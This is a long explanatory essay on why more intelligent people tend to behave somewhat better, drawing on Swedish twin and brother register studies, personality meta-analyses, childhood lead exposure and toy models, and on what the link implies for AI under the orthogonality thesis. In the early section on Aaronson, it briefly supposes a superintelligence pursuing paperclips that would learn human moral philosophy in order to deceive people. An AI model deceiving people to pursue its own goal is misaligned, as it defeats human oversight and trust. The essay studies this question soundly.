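# Why smarter people tend to behave better: shared causes, and what they predict for artificial agents

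## The link between intelligence and good behaviour, and the ways it could arise

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to behave somewhat better toward others. On average they give more to charity, vote more often and commit fewer violent crimes. The differences are mostly small and exceptions are easy to find, but the pattern appears often enough that psychologists, economists and criminologists have tried to explain it.

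Some writers argue that if smarter humans behave better, machines far smarter than any human may behave better still, perhaps without anyone having to build goodness into them. Whether that follows depends on why the human pattern exists. Intelligence might itself improve people's conduct. But the pattern might instead depend on something else, such as a healthy childhood or a sympathy for others that almost every human has from early life, and an intelligent machine could lack that.

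### The inference from people to machines

The macroeconomist Scott Sumner, who taught at Bentley University, argues in the podcast episode *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Doom Debates, 2025) that an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, written by a critic, reports that he thinks agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and that he is cautiously optimistic this will continue once machines overtake people. The critic adds that the animal kingdom shows a similar trend, since cooperation between single cells produced multicellular organisms. Sumner also distinguishes goodness from obedience. An AI that shared the values of its Nazi builders would have less empathy for Jews than one that had abandoned them. Present-day culture probably contains moral mistakes too, and a wiser mind might correct them.

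In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, an essay published in March 2023 while he was working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson starts from education. He thinks learning has changed what people want as well as helping them get it, and he credits it with wider sympathy, the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. Anyone who thinks intelligence and goals are independent in practice would have to regard education as beneficial only in people whose goals are already good and dangerous in everyone else, which Aaronson can't accept. He thinks it usually takes some effort to separate great intelligence from decent goals, though he allows that a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips could exist, much as a person with an IQ of 180 can care about little besides heroin. Such a machine would have to master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people, yet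 never apply it to its own goal, which he considers possible but not trivial.

Aaronson's historical evidence is the Second World War. The Allies had Bohr, Fermi, von Neumann and Turing, while the professors who joined the Nazis were, he says, mostly second-rate, with Heisenberg and Jordan among the few exceptions. He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted abler people. But scientists go where they are safe and welcome, and Nazi rule had driven several of the Allied scientists he names out of Europe. The episode suggests that a moral society can attract talent, but it is weak evidence that intelligence made any of these scientists kinder. Aaronson concedes that A. Q. Khan is a counterexample, since the world would have been better off if Khan had never learned how to build nuclear weapons. He also takes the danger of AI seriously, and puts the chance that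 the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at around 2 per cent.

The critic in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* accepts much of this but splits Sumner's inference into two claims. The first is that cooperative agents, with ethics at least as advanced as ours, will come to dominate the world, which the critic gives a probability above 90 per cent. The second is that those agents will count humans among the beings they cooperate with, and people's treatment of animals makes this less reassuring. People know quite well what happens to factory-farmed chickens, but cost seems to govern what they do about it. Growing human wealth has perhaps improved the treatment of animals a little, but the critic sees no sign that growing intelligence has. Appeals to an expanding moral circle have a further weakness, because people judge the expansion by their current standards,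 so a passing fad would also look like progress.

The *orthogonality thesis* underlies the dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as a claim about all possible agents. It holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. Searching for the best plan is the same sort of work whatever the plan is for. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths, because an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand those truths or be motivated by them.

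Bostrom points out that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override anything it came to believe about right and wrong. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replies that developers cannot write such desires directly into an AI, because its values are whatever training produces. That is a fair description of how developers work, but it does not settle much, since training could produce a stubborn desire as easily as a flexible one. Leonard Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* defends the orthogonality thesis against a range of objections, but concludes only that, if the thesis is right, we cannot assume a superintelligence will have decent goals merely because it is very intelligent. How hard it would be to give it decent goals on purpose remains open.

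Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is easily mistaken for a stronger claim, because "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated" to many people. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the two ideas. Bostrom's weaker claim is that almost any pairing of intelligence and motive is possible. This does not establish the much stronger claim that the two are unrelated among the minds people will actually build, and it is consistent with a positive correlation among humans.

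The link between intelligence and good behaviour in humans challenges the stronger form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals vary independently in machines. Defenders of orthogonality have compared the inference from clever people to clever machines with an inference about rockets. Big rockets blow up less often than small ones, but nobody should assume that a rocket a hundred times larger than any before it would be safe. Big rockets are safer because their explosions cost more, so engineers test them more thoroughly. The obvious reply is that nobody tests the brains of clever people more thoroughly, so if intelligence and goals vary independently in machines, there should be some other explanation of why they don't in humans.

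### What counts as intelligence and as good behaviour

Research on people mostly concerns *general intelligence*, or *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so someone with a large vocabulary also tends to be good at abstract puzzles, and g is the common factor behind those scores. Bostrom instead uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The two overlap a great deal in humans. But g describes how people differ from one another. Machines might not differ along a single factor of this kind, and if they did, it might not correlate with the same other traits.

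*Prosocial behaviour* is action that benefits other people or society, often with some sacrifice by the actor. The definition doesn't depend on motive. Donors may give because they care about the recipients, want to impress an audience, or want to reduce their tax bill. The difference between behaving well and caring about others matters because how far good behaviour is linked to intelligence depends on what researchers measure.

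### How strong the link is

A correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1 per cent of the variation and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 per cent.

In at least some samples, people who score higher on intelligence tests report helping others more often. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, gave 518 Chinese-speaking undergraduates a test of abstract reasoning and questionnaires on altruism, empathy and moral identity, which is the importance a person attaches to being moral. Test scores correlated positively with reported helping, and empathic concern, perspective-taking and moral identity could together account for the association. Cleverer students may therefore help others more because they understand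 them better, but the results also fit other explanations. The students rated their own helping and empathy on the same occasion, and this kind of statistical analysis cannot show which trait came first or whether upbringing shaped all of them.

Economic games, in which players divide or pool real money, don't rely on people's descriptions of themselves. In some experiments higher scorers give more to strangers, while in others they give the same or less. The result seems to depend largely on whether the players will meet again, because a selfish player with foresight also has reason to be generous to a partner who can return the favour. Official records, such as those used in the Swedish register studies of brothers and twins, are better than questionnaires because people can't use them to flatter themselves. But convictions only cover offenders who were caught, and well-paid people have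 less need to steal.

The largest body of evidence comes from personality questionnaires, and it gives little support to the expectation that clever people are kind. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 samples totalling 162,636 people. The table gives the average correlations between intelligence and the traits closest to moral character, with openness for comparison.

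| Trait | Questionnaire | Correlation with intelligence | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | three Big Five measures together | .00 | 109,984 |
| Compassion | Big Five Aspect Scales | .10 | 3,044 |
| Compassion | Big Five Inventory–2 | .01 | 1,477 |
| Altruism | NEO | −.07 | 28,635 |
| Tender-mindedness | NEO | −.05 | 28,635 |
| Honesty–humility | HEXACO | .02 | 32,165 |
| Openness | three Big Five measures together | .17 | 112,737 |

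Agreeableness, the broad trait that covers warmth, trust and consideration, has no correlation with intelligence, and the estimate is precise because it draws on nearly 110,000 people. The correlation for compassion depends on the questionnaire used. The higher figure comes from ten studies and has a plausible range of .03 to .18, while the lower comes from four studies and has a range of −.09 to .11. Altruism and tender-mindedness have slightly negative correlations with intelligence. Women score higher than men on agreeableness, but when Anglim and colleagues adjusted for sex, the correlation with intelligence rose by only about .02. They also estimated that the true correlation for agreeableness varies across study populations, with a standard deviation of .08, so one sample of students could easily show a modest positive link and another a modest negative one.

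Aaronson's view has some support here. Openness to values, which includes a readiness to hold liberal and unconventional views, correlates .16 with intelligence, and such people might have led the way on ending slavery or extending the vote. But the link between intelligence and morality is modest at best and depends heavily on the measure. It seems firmer for what people do than for how warm they say they are. This fits poorly with the idea that intelligence makes people care more. It fits better with the idea that intelligence helps people act on ordinary amounts of caring, or that the circumstances that go with high scores also keep people out of trouble.

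### Five ways the link could arise

The optimists' argument, at least in its simple form, depends on a *direct effect*, meaning that higher intelligence itself makes a person behave better. A cleverer person may reason better about moral questions, or find it easier to see a situation from someone else's side. They may also have more foresight, which helps because the penalties for a crime come later than its rewards. Generosity may also work as a costly signal, a display of ability that only able people can manage.

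A *common cause* is something that differs between people and influences both their intelligence and their conduct. For example, poison in a child's surroundings could lower test scores and weaken self-control. Test scores and self-control would then correlate even if neither affected the other.

A *shared precondition* is something that nearly all humans have, and without which intelligence would not lead to good behaviour. The usual candidate is the capacity for sympathy. Intelligence lets people find better ways to help a stranger, but they would not want to use them if they felt nothing for anyone.

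The fourth explanation is *joint evolution*. Group living may have favoured both social thinking and concern for others, so that the two evolved together in our ancestors. Intelligence would then appear to cause kindness, when in fact both developed under the same conditions.

Finally, human ability covers a *narrow range*. Bostrom asks his readers to imagine the space of all possible minds and to place within it the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. The two seem very different, but their brains have the same kinds of neuron in the same layers, so they are close neighbours in that space. Any pattern that holds between the cleverest and the dullest humans therefore covers a very small interval. Nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a small enough interval, so although Anglim and colleagues found very little curvature in the relation between intelligence and personality,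 this is poor evidence about how the relation continues beyond the human range.

More than one of these explanations may be true. For instance, a direct effect can depend on a shared precondition, which can result from joint evolution.

### Two toy models

Some arithmetic shows how differently a common cause and a shared precondition behave. Suppose that a feature of childhood, C, correlates 0.6 with adult intelligence and 0.3 with adult conduct, and that intelligence has no effect on conduct whatever. With all three on a standard scale (an average of zero and a standard deviation of one):

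intelligence = 0.6 × C + other influences

conduct = 0.3 × C + other influences

The other influences have nothing to do with C or with each other. Intelligence and conduct then move together only through C, and their correlation is the product of the two links:

0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

Suppose a shared cause C, some feature of childhood, produces the whole correlation of 0.18 between intelligence and good conduct. In a survey, people with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the average, would score a modest 0.36 standard deviations above the average on conduct. But if a pill raised someone's IQ from 100 to 130, their conduct would not change, because the pill would not change their childhood. A direct effect of 0.18, with no common cause, would produce the same survey results, so data on intelligence and conduct alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers can distinguish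 them by comparing people with the same C. Among those people, the correlation falls to zero if C was responsible for it and remains if intelligence was. Researchers therefore compare brothers, who share much of their childhood.

A common cause produces a correlation between intelligence and conduct equal to the product of its correlations with each. A factor that correlates 0.3 with both therefore yields a correlation of only 0.09. Reaching 0.18 would take one stronger factor or several weaker ones, such as two unrelated factors that each correlate 0.3 with both.

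Now take a model in which intelligence really does improve conduct, provided that the person has some concern for others:

conduct = b × intelligence × concern

Suppose b is 0.2 and we measure intelligence in units that put almost all humans between 8 and 12. Positive values of conduct mean benefit to others, and negative values mean harm. Human concern varies only a little, say from 0.9 to 1.1.

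| Concern for others | Conduct at intelligence 8 | at 10 | at 12 | at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 2.64 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 1.8 | 2.16 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −10 |

A researcher who studied only humans would work with the top three rows. Each extra unit of intelligence goes with an improvement of about 0.2, and the slope hardly changes from one person to the next. The pill would work in this world, and a comparison of brothers would confirm that intelligence makes people better. Every test would come out in favour of the direct effect, and every test would be right about humans. Yet the 0.2 is really b times concern, and since concern is close to 1 in everyone, nothing in the human data gives that away. In an agent with no concern, the slope is zero. In an agent with a taste for harm it is negative, so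 that greater intelligence makes matters worse. (The last column assumes in addition that the formula still holds far outside the human range, which no human data could check.)

So the within-pair comparison that reveals a common cause can completely miss a shared precondition, which can be found only by looking at minds that lack it.

The two models also show why a trait that everybody shares cannot be a common cause in the first sense. A correlation depends on differences between people. If C were the same for everyone, it would add the same amount to each person's intelligence and the same amount to each person's conduct, so it would not change how people compare with one another. Similarly, oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but it does not explain why one house in the street burned and the others did not.

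If intelligence and empathy evolved together, that might explain why humans are both clever and caring by the standards of most animals, but not why a person who outscores another on a test is also less likely to assault somebody. Writers often speak as if it explained both. *golden rule and agi*, an online essay, cites studies in which more intelligent people are more altruistic, describes signs of empathy in other intelligent species, and suggests that intelligence and empathy perhaps evolve together. This may be correct across species, where group living varies and could well be a common cause of big brains and concern for others. Among humans, the evolved capacity for concern belongs in the second model, where it determines how much behaviour improves with intelligence.

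### Why the inference comes easily

Most people seem to expect smarter machines to behave better, without having drawn that conclusion from register studies. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people to test whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. In one study, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Those told that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high expected it to be more moral than those told the rating was very low. In another, an unintelligent agent suddenly became brilliant, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning. Participants expected the agent to be more moral after the change, and the increase was larger for the AI.

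Participants might have used "moral" to mean only that a cleverer agent knows more about right and wrong, which would be reasonable. So Myers and Everett separated moral competence (knowing the norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgement) from moral motivation (wanting to help, to avoid harm and to be fair). They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. Participants expected competence to rise more, but they expected motivation to rise too. In a study of 362 people, the jump in intelligence raised expected moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and by 0.56 for Tom. Another 365 people, asked directly how much such a jump would change the agent, predicted that its motives would improve by about the same amount whether it was a human or an AI.

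In that last study, participants expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In the other studies, intelligence sometimes raised the perceived danger of an AI, sometimes lowered it slightly and sometimes made no difference. The participants were British volunteers rating imaginary agents on short scales, and their intuitions are not evidence about how machines behave. But these intuitions may explain why so many people find it natural to generalize from clever people to clever machines before they have heard an argument for doing so.

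The intuition may hold up among current AI systems. Myers and Everett cite evidence that the more capable ones match human moral judgements better than the less capable ones. They credit this largely to developers' deliberate safety training, and report that capable models without it do not show the same agreement. If they are right, the pattern resembles the first toy model, with the developer rather than childhood as the shared cause, because a company that can afford to build a very capable model can usually afford to train it to behave. Judging a model's character by its capability would then work fairly well, except where a developer had skipped the training.

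## Brothers and twins in the Swedish registers

For decades Sweden called up nearly all its young men for military service at about 18 and gave them an intelligence test. Every Swede has a personal identity number, which researchers can use to connect a man's score with his donations, convictions and parents. They can therefore find his brothers and test whether a shared childhood explains the link between intelligence and conduct.

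### Giving, voting and cars

The largest study of good conduct is *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, by the Uppsala University economists Elinder and Erixson (2025). It used the test scores of about 1.2 million conscripts, nearly all the Swedish men born between 1951 and 1979. The test had logical, verbal, spatial and technical parts. The conscripts had a reason to try because higher scores led to more attractive postings.

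Elinder and Erixson looked at three kinds of behaviour decades later. A man counted as a donor if he gave at least 200 kronor (about 20 dollars) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. The charities reported gifts to the tax agency, so donors did not need to understand the tax rules to appear in the data. Voting data came from the electoral rolls for the 2009 European Parliament election, in which fewer than half of Swedes voted. They also checked whether the man's household had owned a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity.

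All three rose with the test score. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* gives the figures from the published article, which differ slightly from those in the earlier working paper.

| Behaviour | Rise in likelihood per standard deviation of ability, published | Same, working paper | In percentage points, working paper | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
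| Giving to charity | 40% | 41% | 7.1 | 0.19 |
| Voting | 31% | 30% | 12.8 | 0.26 |
| Eco-friendly car | 14% | 14% | 1.7 | 0.05 |

The 40 per cent rise sounds large partly because few men gave. If 7.1 percentage points is a rise of 41 per cent, about 17 per cent of the men must have given. Giving is a yes-or-no outcome, so its standard deviation is √(0.17 × 0.83), or 0.38, and dividing 0.071 by 0.38 gives a correlation of 0.19. Ability therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in who gives, 7 per cent of the variation in who votes and well under 1 per cent of the variation in who owns such a car. Even so, men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest.

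Elinder and Erixson say only that each of these acts has a prosocial element, and they allow that less intelligent people may help in ways that no register records, such as volunteering. About 3,000 women had also enlisted, all voluntarily. Their giving and voting rose with their scores too, though less steeply in relative terms, while their ownership of eco-friendly cars showed no clear trend.

Another 581 of the men had answered a survey question about their own altruism. Men who scored one standard deviation higher in ability reported 0.15 standard deviations more altruism on average, but Anglim and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between ability and the altruism scale in a sample almost fifty times larger. The survey therefore only weakly supports the idea that the cleverer men cared more. Elinder and Erixson also couldn't check whether the men who described themselves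 as altruistic were the ones who gave, because their agreement with the respondents prevented it.

### How a within-pair comparison works

Clever men tend to have clever parents, who may teach their sons to give and vote. They also tend to grow up in better-off neighbourhoods, with less exposure to hazards such as lead. Elinder and Erixson could not measure all of this, so they used twins to cancel it out. Their model for each twin is:

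conduct = α + β × ability + γ × personality + δ + ε

Here α is a constant that is the same for everyone, and δ is a separate constant for each pair of twins, which stands for everything the two have in common. Personality is a psychologist's rating, made at enlistment, of emotional stability, sociability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The last term, ε, covers whatever else affects that one twin. If we subtract one twin's equation from the other's, α and δ disappear:

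difference in conduct = β × difference in ability + γ × difference in personality + difference in ε

So parents, neighbourhood and school can't influence the estimate of β if they affected both twins equally. Only pairs with different scores contribute to the estimate. In 70 per cent of the pairs, the twins' scores differed by at least one point on the test's nine-point scale, which has a standard deviation of two points.

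The working paper covers 5,890 pairs of male twins. Across all the twins, men who scored one standard deviation higher in ability were 7.6 percentage points more likely to give and 12.9 points more likely to vote, much as in the whole population. Within pairs, these differences fell to 4.7 and 4.8 points. Elinder and Erixson conclude that background factors explain almost half of the original relationship. But 62 per cent of the difference in giving remained within pairs, compared with only 37 per cent for voting, so voting seems to depend more than giving on the home a man came from.

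The gradient for cars barely changed, but it was small and imprecise to begin with. It just reached statistical significance in the working paper. According to Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, it was not significant in the published article, which used 5,786 pairs.

Income does not seem to explain why the higher-scoring twin gives more. The within-pair gradients hardly changed when Elinder and Erixson adjusted for income, education, marriage and children together. In the published version, education explains part of the link, but income still does not. Schools might teach generosity, and cleverer pupils stay in school longer. But Elinder's final grant report, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, describes a Swedish reform that lengthened primary school and gave it a more civic curriculum.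 Pupils in the new schools became no more generous or engaged as citizens than those in the old ones. So if education does increase giving, the effect does not appear to come from an extra year of primary school.

In *Smarter People Are More Prosocial*, the psychologist Stewart-Williams says the twin results strengthen the case that intelligence directly increases prosociality. The results weaken the claim that upbringing explains everything, but they are weaker evidence against a genetic explanation, because Elinder and Erixson identified twins as men with the same parents and the same quarter of birth. That method finds twins reliably but can't distinguish identical twins, who have the same genes, from fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other brothers. In the fraternal pairs, the twin who scored higher may also have inherited other traits that made him more likely to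 give.

### Violent crime among brothers

The crime data include far more pairs, because ordinary brothers are much more common than twins. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime…*, followed 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 and looked for violent-crime convictions up to 2009. They counted offences such as homicide, assault, robbery, arson and unlawful threats, but not sexual crimes. Two earlier sibling studies found no significant link within families, but one had 105 delinquents and the other 411 young twins, too few to detect a modest effect.

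The raw differences are large. In his doctoral thesis, *Violent Crime* (2012), Frisell reports that 20 per cent of the men in the lowest of the nine score groups had at least one such conviction, against 1 per cent in the highest.

Frisell and colleagues summarised the relation with a probit model, in which every man has an unseen propensity to violence, these propensities follow a bell curve, and men above some threshold are convicted. The coefficient is the change in propensity, in standard deviations, for each extra point on the test. Across the population it was −0.19. At that value, if a man has a 6.6 per cent risk of conviction, the average among the full brothers in the study, a man who scores two points lower has a risk of about 13 per cent.

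Adjusting for family income, having a single mother and the size of the town moved the coefficient only from −0.19 to −0.18. But among full brothers it was −0.10, which raises the same man's figure from 6.6 per cent to under 10. Census data on income evidently captures little of what brothers share.

Comparing half-brothers, some raised together and others apart, helped to locate the cause. The more a pair had in common, the weaker the link between intelligence and behavior was.

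| Pairs | Correlation between brothers' scores | Coefficient within pairs | Expected with no family causes, test reliability 0.9 | Expected, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | 0.24 | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | 0.33 | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Full brothers | 0.49 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

### How much of the drop is measurement error

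The last two columns are included because luck in the test scores would lower a within-pair coefficient even if families had no influence on conduct. A conscript may have slept badly or guessed well, for example. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. When men retook an older version of the Swedish test one to four years later, their new scores correlated between 0.80 and 0.89 with their first ones. Frisell and colleagues put the reliability of the newer version at 0.8 to 0.9.

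Luck matters more when we compare brothers, because brothers share much of their ability but none of their luck. Full brothers' scores correlate 0.49, so a comparison between them discards 49 per cent of the variation and keeps 51 per cent. With a reliability of 0.9, luck makes up 10 per cent of the original variation, and all of it survives. Its share of what is left is:

0.10 ÷ 0.51 = 0.196

Real ability now accounts for 80.4 per cent of the variation instead of 90 per cent, and the coefficient shrinks in proportion:

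−0.19 × (0.804 ÷ 0.90) = −0.17

With a reliability of 0.8, the same calculation gives −0.14. The brothers' actual coefficient was −0.10, and sampling error is too small to explain the difference. For random error in the test scores alone to produce −0.10, the test's reliability would have to be between 0.6 and 0.7, which is improbably low.

Family background explains about 40 per cent of the link if −0.10 is compared with −0.17, and about 30 per cent if it is compared with −0.14. Both are fairer comparisons than the raw −0.19, which would put the share at nearly half. For half-brothers raised apart, the coefficient is what luck alone would produce, which leaves nothing for family background to explain. So the influence seems to come mostly from growing up together. Frisell and colleagues suggest parenting, intellectual stimulation, neglect or abuse, but they had no data to test these.

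Twins resemble each other more than other brothers do, so luck should distort a twin comparison more. Surprisingly, Elinder and Erixson report nearly identical results after correcting for reliability. If the twins' scores correlate 0.7, a plausible figure for a mixture of identical and fraternal pairs, and the test has a reliability of 0.9, then by the same arithmetic luck alone would cut each gradient by about a quarter, from 7.6 to 5.6 percentage points for giving and from 12.9 to 9.6 for voting. The actual figures were 4.7 for giving and 4.8 for voting. On these assumptions, family background still explains about half of the link with voting, but perhaps only a sixth of the link with giving.

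### Causes that brothers only partly share

Comparing brothers does not necessarily remove all of the influence of upbringing and half of the influence of genes. Frisell shows in his thesis that the amount removed depends on whether brothers resemble each other more in the hidden cause than in ability.

The childhood feature C from the first toy model, which produced a correlation of 0.18 although intelligence had no effect on conduct, illustrates the problem. Suppose we compare brothers whose intelligence correlates 0.49, as it does among the Swedish full brothers. The false effect that remains is:

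0.18 × (1 − brothers' correlation in C) ÷ (1 − 0.49)

| Brothers' correlation in C | Example of such a cause | False effect of intelligence among brothers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the street they grew up on | 0 |
| 0.8 | how strict their parents were | 0.07 |
| 0.49 | genes with simple additive effects | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | a difficult birth | 0.28 |

(The examples are illustrations, apart from the one for genes.) Comparing brothers removes the effect of a cause they share completely. A cause they share to the same extent as ability looks as strong among brothers as in the general population. One they share less looks stronger among brothers, because brothers are usually alike, and a pair with very different scores has probably had something unusual happen to one of them.

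Comparing full brothers does little to remove a genetic common cause. They share about half of the genes on which people differ, so their correlation in a trait that depends on such genes is about 0.5, almost exactly the same as their correlation in ability. Frisell and colleagues mention impulsivity as a possible cause of this kind. It is about as heritable as intelligence, and a man who inherits a tendency to act without thinking could do badly on a test and also get into fights.

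Hidden causes that brothers share less strongly than ability could have shrunk the coefficient to −0.10 only if they made clever men more violent. Frisell and colleagues consider that unlikely, so they attribute the drop to causes that brothers share more strongly than ability. The remaining coefficient could reflect a direct effect, genes that act on ability and conduct separately, or both. It could also partly reflect who gets caught, since less able offenders may be easier to identify and may fare worse in interrogation and in court.

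Comparing identical twins would remove genetic differences but not all others. Twins can differ in size at birth, and Björkegren, Bütikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Neonatal health and long-term outcomes*, use Swedish and Norwegian registers to relate differences in weight, length and head circumference within twin pairs to later outcomes. If poor growth before birth affected both ability and temperament, it would link ability to conduct within pairs. Frisell adds that identical twins differ in impulsivity as well as intelligence, so a trait like impulsivity could still explain a link found among them.

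DNA may allow a better test. *Polygenic indices* add up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with a trait such as years of education. Chance determines which variants each fraternal twin receives from the parents, so comparing such twins comes closer to an experiment, as *It matters what and where we measure* points out in a study of education and political views. *Learning to give* applies a related method to siblings in Wisconsin and finds that both genes and shared environment contribute to the link between education and prosocial behaviour. However, even a perfect index would leave open the possibility that a variant that affects ability also affects temperament.

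### Fathers' convictions and sons' scores

Genes seem to contribute to the link between cognitive ability and crime. In *Paternal antisocial behavior and sons' cognitive ability*, Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2016) compared the ability scores of 1,177,173 Swedish men according to their fathers' criminal records. Sons of men with a conviction averaged 4.70 on the nine-point scale, compared with 5.22 for other sons. The gap was largest when the father's crime was violent and smallest when it was a traffic offence.

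A violent or unstable father might well harm a child's development. To test this, Latvala and colleagues compared cousins whose fathers were brothers, one with a conviction and one without. If a father's crimes or the troubles that go with them hold his son back, the convicted brother's son should score lower than his cousin on tests of ability, however closely the fathers are related. If genes are responsible, the gap between the cousins should be smaller when the fathers are more alike genetically, and disappear when they are identical twins. They also ran the test in reverse, to see whether a father's ability predicted his son's convictions. In the last column, a figure below 1 means that the sons of abler fathers had lower odds of a conviction.

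| Comparison | Gap in score for sons of fathers with a conviction | Odds of the son's conviction, per point of the father's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | −0.53 | × 0.87 |
| Cousins whose fathers are half-brothers | −0.38 | × 0.86 |
| Cousins whose fathers are full brothers | −0.22 | × 0.93 |
| Cousins whose fathers are identical twins | +0.14 | × 1.12 |

The first pattern is what genes would produce. Only 674 pairs of fathers were identical twins, so the figure of +0.14 is rough, with a plausible range from −0.18 to +0.46. But that range excludes the gap in the whole population, and even the smaller gap among sons of full brothers. In a separate statistical model, genes accounted for 82 per cent of the link between fathers' crimes and sons' scores, and circumstances shared by the wider family accounted for the rest. The reverse test also suggests a genetic link but is much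 less precise. Its range for identical twins, 0.70 to 1.79, includes the population figure.

This is good evidence that a father's offending does not itself lower his son's ability. But comparing cousins does not rule out a direct effect of intelligence on crime. Suppose that low ability makes men more likely to offend, and that sons inherit part of their ability. A father with genes for low ability would then be more likely both to have a conviction and to have a son who scored badly, and the link would still disappear among the sons of identical twins. Frisell similarly points out that if intelligence influences violent crime, any gene that influences intelligence is also, indirectly, a gene for violent crime.

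Frisell and colleagues suspect that the home in which brothers grow up matters, while Latvala and colleagues found that the immediate family environment contributed nothing. These two Swedish studies of crime are in some tension, but they measured different things. Brothers close in age share parents, schools and neighbourhoods during the same years, whereas a father and his son grow up decades apart and usually in different homes. A bad school could harm two brothers without having affected their father.

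### What every conscript had in common

Comparing brothers cannot detect a trait that every conscript had. If the trait makes everyone behave better, it is part of α in Elinder and Erixson's equation, which disappears in the subtraction. If it determines how much good a person does with extra ability, as concern for others does in the second toy model, it is part of β. The within-pair gradient of 4.7 percentage points could then be the effect of intelligence multiplied by an ordinary human amount of sympathy, and the data would look the same. Comparing more brothers would make the estimate more precise but would not separate the two factors.

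The men shared a human nature, but they also lived in the same country, under the same criminal law and with charities that made giving easy. Nearly all could expect to lose their job or reputation if convicted of assault. A clever man may avoid fights because he foresees these consequences. That would be a direct effect of intelligence, but it depends on the consequences existing.

If family causes explained the entire link between intelligence and good behavior in humans, that link would give no reason to expect one in artificial agents. They have no childhood home, and enlarging a model would add ability without adding whatever a good home supplies. The exception would be an influence in training that shaped ability and values together, such as texts from which a model learned both careful reasoning and decent norms. Researchers could run a test similar to comparing brothers by taking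 models of different sizes from one developer, with the same data and safety training, and checking whether the more able ones still behave better. If the developer's training were the common cause, the link should shrink or vanish among these models.

Family causes do not explain the whole human link, however. Well over half of the association with violent crime remains among full brothers after allowing for measurement error, and much of the association with giving remains among twins. If inherited temperament explains the rest, the prediction for machines is the same as for a family cause, because machines do not inherit human genes. If intelligence itself explains it, greater ability should improve the conduct of an artificial agent that already has the sympathy and fear of consequences that nearly all those men had. The Swedish data do not support a prediction either way for an agent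 that lacks that sympathy and fear.

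## Childhood lead and the Perry preschool: causes that act on ability and conduct

Comparing brothers can show that something in childhood contributes to the link between intelligence and good conduct, but not what it is. Lead is one of the few candidates that researchers have measured directly. Children take it in from exhaust fumes, old paint and contaminated soil. If lead both lowers their test scores and worsens their behaviour, it is a common cause of the two.

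### How lead harms a developing brain

*The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022) explains that lead is so harmful to a growing brain because it is chemically similar to calcium, which helps cells grow and nerve cells signal to one another. Young children absorb more lead for their weight than adults do, and the level in their blood peaks at about the age of two, when they put their hands in their mouths most often. Lead also interferes with the growth of connections between nerve cells and disrupts dopamine and serotonin, two of the brain's chemical messengers.

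Cecil, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Decreased Brain Volume in Adults with Childhood Lead Exposure*, scanned the brains of 157 young adults from poor districts of Cincinnati whose blood lead had been measured regularly since infancy. Those with more lead in childhood had lower volume in regions that together made up about 1.2 per cent of the brain's grey matter. The most affected regions were in the prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, which people use to make decisions and regulate their moods, and the loss was much greater in men. Damage there could plausibly affect both reasoning and restraint, but the scans showed a clear link only with adolescent tests of fine motor skills, not with tests of IQ, memory or attention.

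### Test scores in Dunedin, arrests in Cincinnati

Poor children usually take in more lead than rich ones, so it is hard to separate the effects of lead from those of poverty. Dunedin in New Zealand was an exception in the 1970s and 1980s, because most of the lead came from traffic and children of every social class had high levels. Reuben, Caspi and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Childhood Blood Lead Levels With Cognitive Function and Socioeconomic Status*, followed 565 people born there in 1972–73 whose blood was tested for lead at age 11. The average level was 11 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL), about twice the level that American doctors later treated as a concern. Each extra 5 µg/dL was associated with an IQ 1.61 points lower at age 38, after adjusting for childhood IQ, mother's IQ and social background.

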